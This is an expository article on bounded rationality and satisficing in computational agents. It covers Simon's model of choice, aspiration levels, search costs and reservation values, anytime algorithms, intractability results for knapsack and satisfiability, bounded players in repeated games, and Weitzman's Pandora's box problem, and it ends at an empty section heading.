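# Bounded rationality and satisficing in computational agents

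## Maximising, satisficing and the idea of bounded rationality

Bounded rationality is rational choice by an agent with limited information, time and computing power. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Economists have usually modelled the rational agent as a maximiser, which chooses an option with the highest expected payoff among those available. In satisficing, the best-known alternative, the agent searches until it finds an option that meets a set standard, then takes it. The social scientist Herbert Simon developed the ideas of bounded rationality and satisficing in the 1950s. Researchers still dispute how the two relate to maximising.

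### Options, outcomes and expected payoff

An option is anything the agent could choose, such as an action, a plan, a strategy or a candidate answer. Each option has one or more possible outcomes, and a payoff function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. If the agent does not know which outcome will follow, it can calculate the option's expected payoff by multiplying each outcome's payoff by its probability and adding up the results.

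The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses two gambles as an example. In the first, the agent loses €10 or wins €20 with equal probability. In the second, the agent loses €10 with probability 2/3 and wins €20 with probability 1/3. Suppose the agent can also take €4 for certain, and that payoff is, for now, simply money.

| Option | Calculation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
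| Even gamble | ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 | 5 |
| Worse gamble | ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 | 0 |
| Certain €4 | 1 × 4 | 4 |

An agent can take a certain €4 or an even gamble between winning €20 and losing €10. If payoffs are measured in euros, the gamble has an expected value of 5, so a maximiser takes it. But an agent that needs its last €10 for tonight's meal might value the loss at −30 instead of −10. The gamble is then worth −5, and a maximiser takes the €4. An agent can't maximise without a payoff function, and changing that function can reverse its choice.

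The usual justification for weighing payoffs by probability is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It assumes that an agent can rank any two gambles, never ranks them in a circle, and treats no gamble as infinitely better than another. It also assumes that mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, never reverses the agent's preference between them. Under these conditions, some payoff function exists for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected payoff. The theorem describes the pattern of an agent's preferences and does not require the agent to calculate anything, which is why the economist Milton Friedman could defend models in which people behave "as if" they maximised. An agent that actually sets out to maximise has a harder task, because it must do the calculation.

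### Simon's elements of choice

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) breaks a decision into elements that apply to both maximisers and more limited agents. One of his examples is a chess player, White, about to make the 20th move of a game.

- A is the set of options, in this case every move open to White.
- The considered set, written Å, is the part of A that the agent examines: the handful of moves White thinks about.
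- S is the set of outcomes, for instance the positions the game might have reached by the 30th move.
- V(s) is the payoff of outcome s, a number for how good that position is for White.
- Information links options to outcomes. For each option a there is a set Sₐ of outcomes that might follow, depending here on how both sides play on.
- Sharper information, where the agent has it, gives the probability Pₐ(s) that outcome s follows option a.

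A maximiser picks the option in A for which the sum of Pₐ(s) × V(s), taken over all the outcomes in Sₐ, is largest. Without probabilities it needs some other rule. Simon lists the max-min rule, under which the agent looks only at the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is best. (In the money example that means the certain €4.)

A maximiser must be able to specify exactly what might happen after each option, attach a payoff to every outcome, and rank all the outcomes on one scale, however unlike they are. It must also know the probability of each outcome. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) added that the classical model assumes the agent knows every option open to it and is certain how it will value the consequences in the future.

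An agent with all this knowledge still has to do the computing. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gave the example of a person betting on a remote digit of π, who would have to work out the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the work cost more than the prize.

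Simon responded by treating such limits as part of the problem the agent faces. An animal's top speed restricts what it can do, but the animal is not irrational for failing to run faster. He suggested that limits on computation may belong in the definition of rational choice in the same way.

The considered set allows for one kind of limit. An agent that looks at five moves out of thirty and plays the best of the five is maximising over a narrow set. This differs from playing the first good move it finds, and an agent may do either or both. The considered set can also change. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option promised either large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were reluctant to keep to the options he had allowed and tried to invent safer ones.

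### The satisficing procedure

Simon's alternative to maximising rests on the aspiration level, the payoff at or above which an option counts as good enough. He took the idea from psychologists, Kurt Lewin among them, who had studied how people set goals for themselves. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, reduce the basic procedure to three steps:

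1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until an option meets or exceeds it, and take that option.
3. If no option has met it within a fixed period, change the level and go back to step 2.

A satisficing agent only has to recognise whether an option is good enough. Unlike a maximiser, it does not have to know what the unexamined options are worth or how its choice compares with them. In chess, this can greatly reduce the search. In two middle-game positions, Simon looked for a move that led to a clearly won position rather than the best move, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

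Satisficing makes the outcome depend on the order of search. A maximiser that examines every option will get the same payoff in any order, whereas a satisficer takes the first good-enough option it finds. Simon admitted that this makes some choices hard to predict. A chess player who finds a forced mate will normally play it without checking for another, so an observer would have to know where the player looks first to predict which mate the player will choose.

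Simon developed the idea before he named it. By his own account, it began in Milwaukee in 1934–5, where he was studying how the city ran its playgrounds. Two officials who seemed to share the same goals could not agree on how to divide money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children's play. According to economics textbooks, they should have balanced the marginal return on one against the marginal return on the other, but nobody had a way to measure either. Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior* grew out of puzzles of this kind. He first stated the idea formally in the 1955 paper, but used neither of the now-familiar terms there. As Artinger and colleagues note, he introduced "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in a 1956 sequel about a simple organism that has to keep itself fed. "Bounded rationality" followed in his 1957 book *Models of Man*, according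 to the historian Daston (2015) and to Giarlotta and Petralia's *Simon's bounded rationality* (2024).

### Three claims about satisficing

People who defend satisficing may be defending any of three claims, and evidence for one of them often does nothing for the others.

The descriptive claim is that agents search until they find something good enough. Simon first argued for it on the grounds that he saw no evidence that people facing complex choices perform the maximiser's computations, or could. This does not show that they satisfice, and he acknowledged that his own proposals rested on "casual empiricism". Market data do little to settle the question. In the 1978 lecture Simon pointed out that demand curves slope downwards under many decision rules, because a higher price shrinks what any buyer can afford, maximiser or not. Observing how people choose is more informative. Artinger and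 colleagues describe a study of the online used-car market in which virtually all the dealers started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold, which matches the three-step procedure almost exactly.

The policy claim is that stopping at good enough is the best thing to do once the costs of searching and thinking count. The economist George Stigler made the case for search in 1961, also using the example of used cars. He argued that a buyer should keep looking until the cost of one more search equals its expected gain. On this view, satisficing is maximising with those costs included. Giarlotta and Petralia likewise observe that an agent with computational costs in its payoff function is back at the standard maximisation problem. The aspiration level is then the result of a calculation, which an agent can get wrong, rather than a matter of taste. Simon did not dispute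 the mathematics, and had worked out such a level himself for a person selling a house. He objected that the calculation requires estimates of the costs and returns of search, in a situation that was already too complicated for the agent to maximise in.

A stronger claim is that meeting a suitable aspiration level is itself the standard of rationality for a limited agent, not just a substitute for something better. Some of what Simon wrote supports this. In 1955 he insisted that how an agent should behave given its limits is a separate question from how its capacities might be enlarged. He also discussed choices with no common measure, such as between two jobs that differ in salary, climate and prestige. If the agent cannot put these on one scale, there may be no best job, but it can still require a minimum of each. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him in 1957 as saying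 that people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize", and interprets the early Simon as keeping expected utility as the standard of rational choice. That reading seems right for most of what he wrote in the 1950s. Even in the 1955 paper, he allowed that judging which of two procedures is more rational usually requires a broader criterion that covers both.

A rule can accurately describe how someone chooses without being a good rule to follow. A shopper who buys the first tolerable coat, when a better one at the same price is on the next hanger, is satisficing, but the policy is a poor one because looking at the next coat would have taken only a second. Conversely, a rule for when to stop searching might be the best available even if nobody followed it.

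Much of the research bears on only the first two claims. Katsikopoulos and Lan (2011), in *Herbert Simon's spell on judgment and decision making*, identify two goals in Simon's work, to find out how people decide and whether those processes lead to good decisions. Artinger and colleagues conclude that satisficing is typically inferior to optimising when the agent knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but can do better than more complex methods when the agent does not know them. This result is important for the policy claim, but it does not affect the standard claim, because the studies compare methods by profit or predictive accuracy, and more of either is always better.

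### A running example

A simple search problem allows a numerical comparison of these ideas. An agent receives offers one at a time. Each offer is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely regardless of earlier offers. The agent's payoff is the value of the offer it accepts. It can accept any offer received so far, whereas Simon's house seller lost each offer on turning it down. In Simon's terms, A contains every offer that might arrive, and the considered set contains those that have arrived.

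Suppose the first four offers are 0.42, 0.71, 0.35 and 0.86. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8 takes the fourth. With a level of 0.7, it would have taken the second. If it starts at 0.8 and lowers the level to 0.7 after three offers fall short, it can accept the 0.71 at once, because that offer is still open.

The expected length of an agent's search rises steeply with its aspiration level, α. Each new offer has a probability of 1 − α of being good enough, so the search takes 1/(1 − α) offers on average, and the accepted offer averages (1 + α)/2. At α = 0.8, the agent sees an average of 5 offers and gets an average payoff of 0.9. At 0.9 it sees 10 offers and gets 0.95, and at 0.99 it sees 100 offers and gets 0.995. Raising α from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore makes the search ten times as long but adds only 0.045 to the average payoff.

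A maximiser that can draw as many offers as it likes, without penalty, always has a reason to draw again. Whatever offer it holds, say 0.97, the next one might be higher, and it loses nothing by looking. If it always acts on that reason, it never accepts an offer.

Three changes to the payoff function can give the agent a reason to stop searching. It can subtract a penalty for search and computation from its payoff, and stop once the penalty for seeking another offer would exceed the expected improvement. It can cap its payoff, so that anything above the cap adds no value, and stop once it has an offer that reaches the cap. Or it can adopt an indifference threshold, ε, the smallest difference in payoff that it treats as a reason to prefer one option to another, and stop once no offer could beat its current one by at least ε.

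## What limits an agent's search: time, computation and the kinds of option considered

In the running example, the agent can draw offers for as long as it likes, compare any two instantly, and accept any offer it draws. But most agents run short of time, face problems that take too much computation to solve, or never consider the kind of option that would serve them best. Extra time removes only some of these limits.

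### Time

Suppose an agent can draw up to nine offers, with values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and there is no penalty for drawing more. It should draw all nine and take the best, for an average payoff of 0.9, since the best of n offers averages n/(n + 1). A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8, which takes the best of the nine if none reaches that level, draws only 4.3 offers on average but gets an average payoff of 0.876. Stopping early lowers its average payoff by 0.024, which is worthwhile only if it has another use for the time.

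If the delay from each offer reduces the payoff by 0.01, the satisficer averages 0.833, compared with 0.81 for the agent that draws all nine. Unlike a fixed deadline, a penalty for delay gives the agent a reason to stop searching before it has to.

Either way, the agent needs something to act on when it stops. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, coined the term "anytime algorithm" for a program that has a usable answer whenever it is interrupted. Such a program can pause and resume with almost no overhead, and its answers improve steadily with time. The agent in the running example qualifies because it keeps its best offer so far, which averages 1/2 after one draw, 2/3 after two and 3/4 after three. A program that reports only after checking every option does not qualify, because stopping it early leaves the agent without an answer.

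Some programs must be given the deadline before they start, because it determines how they divide their time. Such a program can be turned into an anytime algorithm by running it for one second, then afresh for two, four, eight and so on, and keeping the answer from the last finished run. At worst, the interruption comes just before a run ends, and the answer is one the program could have produced in about a quarter of the elapsed time.

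Dean and Boddy's main example is a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. The robot has to classify each object before the object reaches the end of the belt, and the longer it analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right. Several objects may need analysis at once. If longer analysis brings diminishing returns, the robot can plan by working backwards from the last deadline, giving each slice of time to the object whose classification would improve most, among those that will still be on the belt then.

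Say a robot has to classify two objects, one of which reaches the end after four seconds and the other after six, and t seconds of analysis give a probability of t/(t + 1) of classifying an object correctly. The last two seconds can only go to the later object. The robot should spend three of the first four seconds on the earlier object and one on the later, so that each gets three seconds in total and the robot averages 1.5 correct classifications. A robot that always worked on the object with the nearest deadline would spend four seconds on the first and two on the second, and average 1.47. The better robot doesn't use an aspiration level. It leaves the first object because another second of analysis will improve the average more if spent on the second.

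Dean and Boddy consider the drawbacks of delay separately. If a robot only needs to minimize the total time it spends planning and acting, it should stop planning when another second of planning would save less than a second of action. For example, if t seconds of planning produce a route that takes 16/t seconds to follow, the robot should plan for four seconds and move for four. Information can also become outdated during a delay. If the robot plans from a single sensor reading, taking the reading later gives it a more accurate picture but leaves less time to plan.

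Zilberstein's survey *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996) covers problems where an agent can't compute the optimal answer and those where doing so isn't worth the computation. AI agents have made this distinction more important. Operating systems impose fixed limits from outside and kill a program that exceeds them. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that AI agents need budgets they can reason about, so that they spend more on valuable goals and simplify their approach when money or time runs low. Without such a budget, an agent that looks after a cloud service might respond to a fault by starting more and more programs, and its owner would discover the cost only afterwards.

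### Computation

The conveyor-belt robot has a harder planning problem if its analysis yields nothing until it is complete. It then has to decide which objects to think about at all. If they all share a deadline, this is the knapsack problem, a standard example in the theory of computation. An agent has a bag that can carry a limited weight, and a list of items, each with a weight and a value. Its options are the sets of items that fit, and the payoff of each is its total value. (For the robot, the weights are seconds of analysis and the bag is the time available.)

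With n items, there are 2ⁿ sets to check. A computer that checks a billion sets a second needs about one second for 30 items and more than 36 years for 60. Doubling its speed or the time it has lets it handle only one more item.

Cleverer methods need far fewer steps in many cases. If the weights are whole kilograms and the bag holds 100 of them, a table with one row per item and one column per kilogram solves the 60-item problem in about 6,000 steps. But this method becomes too slow when the weights have many significant digits, and the general problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any of them. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n² or n³. If P ≠ NP, as is generally assumed, no method solves every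 case of an NP-hard problem quickly, though a method may quickly solve most of the cases that an agent meets.

It is tempting to think that an agent can avoid the difficulty by asking for a good packing instead of the best one. Take a bag that holds 10 kg and three items:

| Item | Weight (kg) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 9 |

An obvious approach is to pack the items with the highest value per kilogram first. The agent packs A, finds that nothing else fits, and has a payoff of 12. The best packing is B and C, worth 18. How much work a satisficer has to do depends on its aspiration level:

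- At 12, the obvious packing is good enough.
- At 15, the agent has to look further and find B and C.
- At 19, no packing is good enough, but the agent may have to rule out every combination to be sure.
- At 20, it can give up at once. If it were allowed to cut items up, it could fill the last 4 kg with four-fifths of B and reach 19.2, and no packing of whole items can beat that.

The same shortcuts work for larger bags. If every item fits on its own, either the obvious packing or the single most valuable item is worth at least half of the upper bound found by allowing items to be cut up. The agent can therefore quickly meet any level below half the bound and rule out any level above the bound, so the difficult levels lie between the two.

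When the level k can be chosen freely, deciding whether any packing reaches k is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. An agent that could always decide this quickly could also maximise quickly. In the example, where the three items are worth 30 together, the agent could ask whether any packing reaches 16, 24, 20, 18 and 19, in that order, and learn that the best payoff is 18. It could then find the packing by removing items one at a time and asking whether 18 was still possible.

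In the knapsack problem, an agent can easily check that a packing fits and reaches its target value by adding up the weights and values. No comparably short check is known for showing that no such packing exists. So when a satisficer has searched for a while and found nothing, it often can't tell whether its target is out of reach or it has been looking in the wrong place.

In the satisfiability problem, an agent is given a list of clauses, such as "a is true or b is false", and must decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2012) compares this problem with two others, one in which the agent must satisfy as many clauses as possible and one in which it must satisfy at least λ clauses, where λ is an aspiration level.

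| Requirement | Clauses of any length | At most two variables in each clause |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy every clause | Hard | Easy |
| Satisfy as many as possible | Hard | Hard |
| Satisfy at least λ clauses | Hard | Easy if λ is fairly low |

It is easy to find out whether an assignment can satisfy every clause when the clauses are short. When they are longer, the problem is hard in general, even if the agent only needs to satisfy a fraction λ of them. The choice of λ still matters, because any assignment or its exact opposite satisfies at least half the clauses, so an agent that accepts half needs to try at most two assignments.

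### When a threshold makes the search easier

An aspiration level saves a lot of work when good options are common. If one packing in a thousand is good enough, an agent that tries packings at random will need about a thousand attempts, whether the list has 30 items or 60. Random search is impractical if only one packing in 2⁶⁰ is good enough. The running example is an easy case because a fixed fraction of offers, 1 − α, always meets the level.

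An aspiration level can also help when good options are rare but easy to recognise. In the two chess positions where Simon cut roughly 10²⁴ legal sequences to fewer than 100 lines of play, the search started from positions that a player would recognise as clearly won. White picks a move that leads to such a position if Black replies in a certain way, then looks at Black's other replies. If one spoils the plan, White drops the move and tries another. If one leads to another clearly won position, White adds that position to the list of targets. Simon pointed out that this saves work only if a good share of won positions are also clearly won.

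The aspiration level accounts for only part of the reduction in search. A total of 10²⁴ sequences over sixteen moves implies about 32 legal moves per turn. To prove that a move wins, White needs only one good move at each of its turns but must deal with every legal reply by Black, which leaves about 10¹² lines over eight replies. To reduce these to 100, White must recognise won positions early, play moves that leave Black few replies, or ignore replies that look bad. Ignoring replies narrows the set of options considered, so White may miss one that refutes its plan.

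### Whether heuristics avoid the difficulty

A common answer is that people and programs use heuristics, quick rules that usually give good results. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that this may be true, but deny that it explains how anyone solves an NP-hard problem. If a psychologist claims that people always find the best packing, and that they do it with a quick heuristic, the two claims predict different choices whenever the heuristic misses the best packing. The psychologist would do better to say that people solve an easier problem, and to identify that problem.

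Van Rooij and colleagues also show that, if P ≠ NP, the errors can't be limited in any of three ways, because each would give the agent a quick, exact method. If a heuristic failed in only a finite number of cases, a programmer could store the right answers to those cases in a table. If a fixed toolbox of heuristics always included one that got the answer right, and the agent could tell which, it could run them all and use that answer. If a heuristic always came within, say, three changes of the best answer, the agent could try every set of up to three changes.

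In the argument about changes, closeness depends on how much of the answer differs, but an agent choosing what to pack cares about lost payoff. Quick methods for the knapsack problem guarantee a payoff within 1% of the best, though the packing they find may have little in common with the best one. The argument is therefore a serious problem for the claim that heuristics explain perfect maximising, but a much smaller one for satisficers.

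Friedman's claim that agents merely behave "as if" they maximise does not help either. In a 2018 paper, van Rooij, Wright, Kwisthout and Wareham examine five interpretations of that phrase and conclude that none of them avoids the computational problem. An agent whose choices match the best option in every case has solved the problem of finding that option, whatever internal process it uses.

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, treat the choice of heuristics as a search problem too. Given a set of situations, a set of actions and a score for each action in each situation, the task is to find a collection of quick rules whose average score meets a required minimum. This is NP-hard even when the minimum is far below the best possible score. Choosing heuristics therefore remains computationally hard under satisficing,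 as choosing packings does.

Defenders of heuristics reply that individuals don't have to solve this problem, because evolution has already solved it for them. Rich and colleagues answer that evolution is itself a search, by random mutation and selection, and is subject to the same limits. A classical maximiser would be easier to evolve, since a program that checks every option can be very short, but an animal that inherited it would take impossibly long to decide anything.

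The reply is stronger than this suggests. The hardness result rules out a method that works for every possible environment, but evolution only had to find rules that worked in the environments that existed. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly", meaning that agents tend to face problems they can solve. They add that this isn't yet an explanation, because nobody has specified which features of the world make it so. This gap matters for treating heuristics as a standard of rationality. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2021) points out that the case for doing so assumes that people can do what they ought to do, and intractability threatens that assumption.

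### Kinds of option

An agent may not have considered an option because the search hasn't reached it yet, or because the agent never generates options of that type. When an agent packs a bag, a longer search may find a way of packing it that the agent hasn't tried. But if the agent only lists what could go in the bag, it will never consider carrying one item in a coat pocket, however long it searches or however fast it computes.

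AI agents can combine tools in ways their designers never foresaw, but as Foster notes, their available actions, interfaces, permissions and computing power still constrain them. Some of these constraints remove options altogether. For example, an agent with no permission to spend money can't buy a spare part. Others leave an option available but keep the agent from considering it, as when an agent could write a new tool but only looks through the list of tools it was given.

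A satisficer that finds nothing good enough can lower its aspiration level. Simon described an alternative, in which the agent keeps its level and widens the set of options it considers. Suppose the agent in the running example has a level of 0.8, but its only dealer makes offers spread evenly between 0 and 0.7. It could search forever without success. If it lowers its level to 0.6, it will need seven offers on average and get about 0.65. If instead it finds a second dealer, whose offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it can keep its level of 0.8 and, as before, will need five offers on average and get about 0.9.

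The agent may not know that a second dealer exists, or what it would cost to find one. Simon called an agent more persistent the more it responds to failure by widening the set of options it considers rather than lowering its aspiration level. He thought that an agent that finds satisfactory options easily may narrow its set. The best degree of persistence, like the best aspiration level, depends on search costs that Simon thought agents generally don't know.

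An agent also has to stop searching at some point. In *Decisions over Sequences*, Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2026) study rules for choosing from an endless sequence drawn from a finite set of alternatives. A rule such as "wait for a job that pays at least £40,000" may never stop, because such a job may never come up. They prove that any rule that stops on every possible sequence has a fixed limit on how many entries it examines.

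To see why, suppose there were no maximum. Then there would be an infinite list of sequences, with the rule stopping later on each than on the one before. Since there are only finitely many alternatives, infinitely many of these sequences must start with the same alternative. Infinitely many of those must also share a second entry, and so on. Stringing the shared entries together gives a sequence on which the rule never stops, which contradicts the assumption that it always stops.

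A rule with a fixed maximum, such as a satisficer's rule of giving up after a set number of alternatives, needs only limited memory, so a finite automaton can carry it out. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states, and each input moves it from its current state to the next.

### Players that can't count the rounds

Game theorists have used finite automata to impose an especially strict limit on kinds of option, under which a player may use only strategies that a machine of a certain size can carry out. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that this can make cooperation possible in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Smith (2004), in *Bounded Rationality :: Bounded Models*, illustrates the game with these payoffs, with the row player's first:

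| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so they both get 1 when they could both have had 3. Playing a known number of rounds doesn't help perfectly rational players. They will defect in the last round because the other player can't punish them afterwards. That leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect in every round.

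The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It needs two states, one in which it cooperates and one in which it defects. Over ten rounds, some possible strategies against it earn the following totals:

| Strategy against tit-for-tat | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 30 |
| Defect only in round 10 | 31 |
| Defect in rounds 9 and 10 | 29 |
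| Defect only in round 5 | 28 |
| Defect throughout | 13 |

Against tit-for-tat, a machine can do better than steady cooperation only by defecting in the last round and no other, which requires it to count rounds. Tit-for-tat cooperates until the machine defects, so until then the machine receives the same input every round and its current state alone determines the next. To defect only in the tenth and last round, it needs nine different cooperating states followed by a defecting one, or ten in all. A machine with nine states, one of them defecting, has at most eight cooperating states, so it must repeat one within the first nine rounds. It then keeps cycling through the same cooperating states and never reaches the state in which it would defect.

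If neither player's machine can have more than nine states, neither player can gain by abandoning tit-for-tat while the other sticks to it. Cooperation in all ten rounds is therefore an equilibrium. (Players who ignored a gain as small as 1 would also cooperate, however many states they had.) Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so the limit allows cooperation without ensuring it.

Preferring machines with fewer states has a different effect from limiting the number of states. In 1986 Ariel Rubinstein analysed an infinitely repeated game in which players prefer a simpler machine if it earns just as much. If both players use tit-for-tat, either could earn just as much with a one-state machine that always cooperates, so each would prefer to switch. But a player that switched could not punish defection, and the other could exploit it.

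Cooperation can survive even when the machines are large enough to count the rounds. Smith describes a 1994 theorem by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis for a game of n rounds. For any positive shortfall δ, there is an equilibrium in which both players average at least 3 − δ per round, as long as one of the machines has fewer than 2^(cn) states, where c = δ/(6(1 + δ)). With 1,000 rounds and a shortfall of 0.1, the limit is about 36,000 states, far more than a machine needs to count to 1,000.

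In the equilibrium, each player opens with a random series of moves that serves as its business card. The players then cooperate for long stretches, interrupted by sequences of moves that depend on both cards. A player that gets a sequence wrong faces defection for the rest of the game. Storing all the possible cards uses up the states a machine would need to count the rounds.

This is an unconvincing account of human cooperation. Smith points out that people cooperate in games of ten rounds, although they can surely count that far, and that they often do so even when they know the argument for defecting. The models are more useful for showing how a limit on options can affect the players. Each player is a maximiser, since it chooses the best machine allowed. Extra options can't leave a maximiser acting alone worse off if comparing them takes no time or computation, but in a repeated game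 they can leave both players worse off, because each has to take into account what the other can now do.

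## Subtracting the cost of search and computation from the payoff

Suppose each draw in the running example now costs c, in the same units as the offers. The agent's payoff is the value of the offer it accepts, minus c for each offer it has drawn. The agent still maximises this payoff, but it no longer has a reason to keep drawing forever.

### The reservation value

Say the agent's best offer so far is z. If the next offer, X, is higher, the agent gains X − z. If X is lower, the agent gains nothing, since it can still accept z. The gain from one more draw is therefore max(X − z, 0), and the draw is worth making as long as the expected gain exceeds c. The reservation value is the z at which the two are equal:

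c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

E is the expected value. When offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the next offer exceeds z with probability 1 − z, and by (1 − z)/2 on average when it does. The expected gain is the product of these, (1 − z)²/2, and setting it equal to c gives z = 1 − √(2c).

At c = 0.02 the reservation value is 0.8. An agent holding 0.7 can expect to gain 0.045 from another draw, so it should draw again. An agent holding 0.9 can expect to gain only 0.005, so it should stop. The agent therefore takes the first offer of at least 0.8. As before, this takes five draws and yields 0.9 on average, and subtracting 0.1 for the draws leaves an expected net payoff of 0.8.

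| Cost per draw | Reservation value | Average draws | Average offer accepted | Average net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The net payoff matches the reservation value in every row. *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter of Thomas Ferguson's textbook on optimal stopping, derives this result for offers from any fixed distribution with finite variance. An agent holding an offer worth exactly the reservation value z is indifferent between keeping it and continuing to search, so continuing must also be worth z.

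The agent only has to look one draw ahead. Its best offer never gets worse, so if another draw isn't worth the cost now, it won't be later. The agent passes over only offers below 0.8 and never goes back to them, so the same rule is best for a seller who loses each offer by turning it down.

At this cost, the maximiser behaves exactly like a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8. If the cost of a draw rises to 0.08, the maximiser will accept 0.6, while the satisficer may keep searching for 0.8.

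A satisficer that has to guess its aspiration level should probably guess low. If values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and each draw subtracts 0.02 from the payoff, a level of α gives an average net payoff of (1 + α)/2 − 0.02/(1 − α). The best level is 0.8. Levels of 0.6 and 0.9 both give 0.75, so aiming 0.1 too high loses as much as aiming 0.2 too low. A level of 0.95 gives only 0.575.

### Selling a house

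Simon worked out a similar rule in an appendix to his 1955 paper. In his example, a person selling a house sets an acceptance price each day. If any offers exceed it, the seller takes the highest. Otherwise, the seller keeps the house and sets a new price the next day. Simon proved that the best acceptance price on any day equals the expected proceeds of keeping the house and setting the best prices from then on.

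Simon's seller pays no fee for an offer, so something else has to make waiting unattractive. Prices might be falling, or the seller might value later money less. In Simon's simplest case, there is a last day on which the house is sure to sell, so the seller can work out the prices backwards from that day.

Suppose a seller receives one offer a day for five days, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and must accept whatever comes on day 5. That last offer will average 0.5, so the acceptance price on day 4 is 0.5. If waiting is worth v, the chance to take today's offer or wait is worth (1 + v²)/2. Day 4 is therefore worth 0.625, which becomes the acceptance price for day 3. Continuing backwards gives acceptance prices of 0.695 for day 2 and 0.742 for day 1, and the seller can expect 0.775 overall. The acceptance price falls every day because fewer offers remain, even though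 the offers get no worse on average.

Once the prices are set, the seller only has to compare each offer with a number. Setting them is much harder. Simon remarked that it takes "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of offers on all the later days. He contrasted this with a more "bumbling" seller, who assumes some price at which the house will certainly go by a given date, starts high, watches what comes in and adjusts until an offer is acceptable. This seller never calculates a probability. (Calculation takes effort too, and the exact solution leaves that effort out of the payoff.)

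### Options that differ

An agent can often choose where to look next, unlike the house seller, who cannot choose which buyer calls. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined Pandora facing several closed boxes, each with its own opening cost and a known probability distribution over rewards. She opens them one at a time and, when she stops, keeps the best reward she has found.

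Her best policy is to calculate a reservation value for each box separately, using the formula above, and open the boxes in order from the highest reservation value to the lowest. She stops when the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

In Weitzman's main example, a firm wants a cheaper way to make a product. It can develop a process called alpha, another called omega, or both, but will use only one. Without the delays and interest that Weitzman included, the figures are as follows:

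| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | 15 | 20 |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
| Expected savings minus cost | 62.5 | 28 |
| Reservation value | 70 | 140 |

The reservation value is 70 for alpha, since 15 = ½ × (100 − 70), and 140 for omega, since 20 = 0.2 × (240 − 140). Alpha is cheaper, safer and better on average, but the firm should develop omega first because that gives an expected payoff of 78, compared with 75 for starting with alpha.

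*Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023), a survey, explains the intuition for an example of this kind. If the firm starts with alpha, it will go on to develop omega whatever alpha yields, since even a saving of 100 is below 140. If it starts with omega, it has a one in five chance of finding the 240 and avoiding the 15 it would spend on alpha. That chance is worth 3, which is the entire difference in expected payoff between the two orders. In Weitzman's version, omega takes two periods to develop, alpha takes one, and interest is 10% per period. Omega still comes first, but by a smaller margin, with an expected payoff of 56.3 against 55.9.

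A box's bad outcomes often don't affect its place in the order. If alpha's lower saving were 0 instead of 55, its reservation value would still be 70. Pandora opens a box early for the chance of a reward good enough to end the search, and if the reward is low, she can still open the others. This favours trying long shots early, even when she is more likely to end up with a safer option.

The rule also saves a great deal of computation. With twenty boxes, a direct solution would have to find the best move for each of more than a million combinations of open and closed boxes, while the rule requires Pandora to calculate only twenty reservation values.

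Because Pandora opens the most promising boxes first, the reward she needs to stop falls as she goes on. A satisficer similarly lowers its aspiration level after a run of failures, but Pandora's threshold falls on the same schedule whatever she finds in the earlier boxes.

Weitzman warned that the rule depends heavily on his assumptions. The rewards must be independent, so that opening one box reveals nothing about another, and Pandora must know the costs and probabilities in advance. She also can't take a box without opening it. *Pandoras box*, a later paper on the same problem, removes this last restriction and finds that ranking the boxes by fixed scores is no longer optimal in general. This matters for an agent deciding what to think about, because it can usually choose an option it hasn't examined.

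### The value of computation

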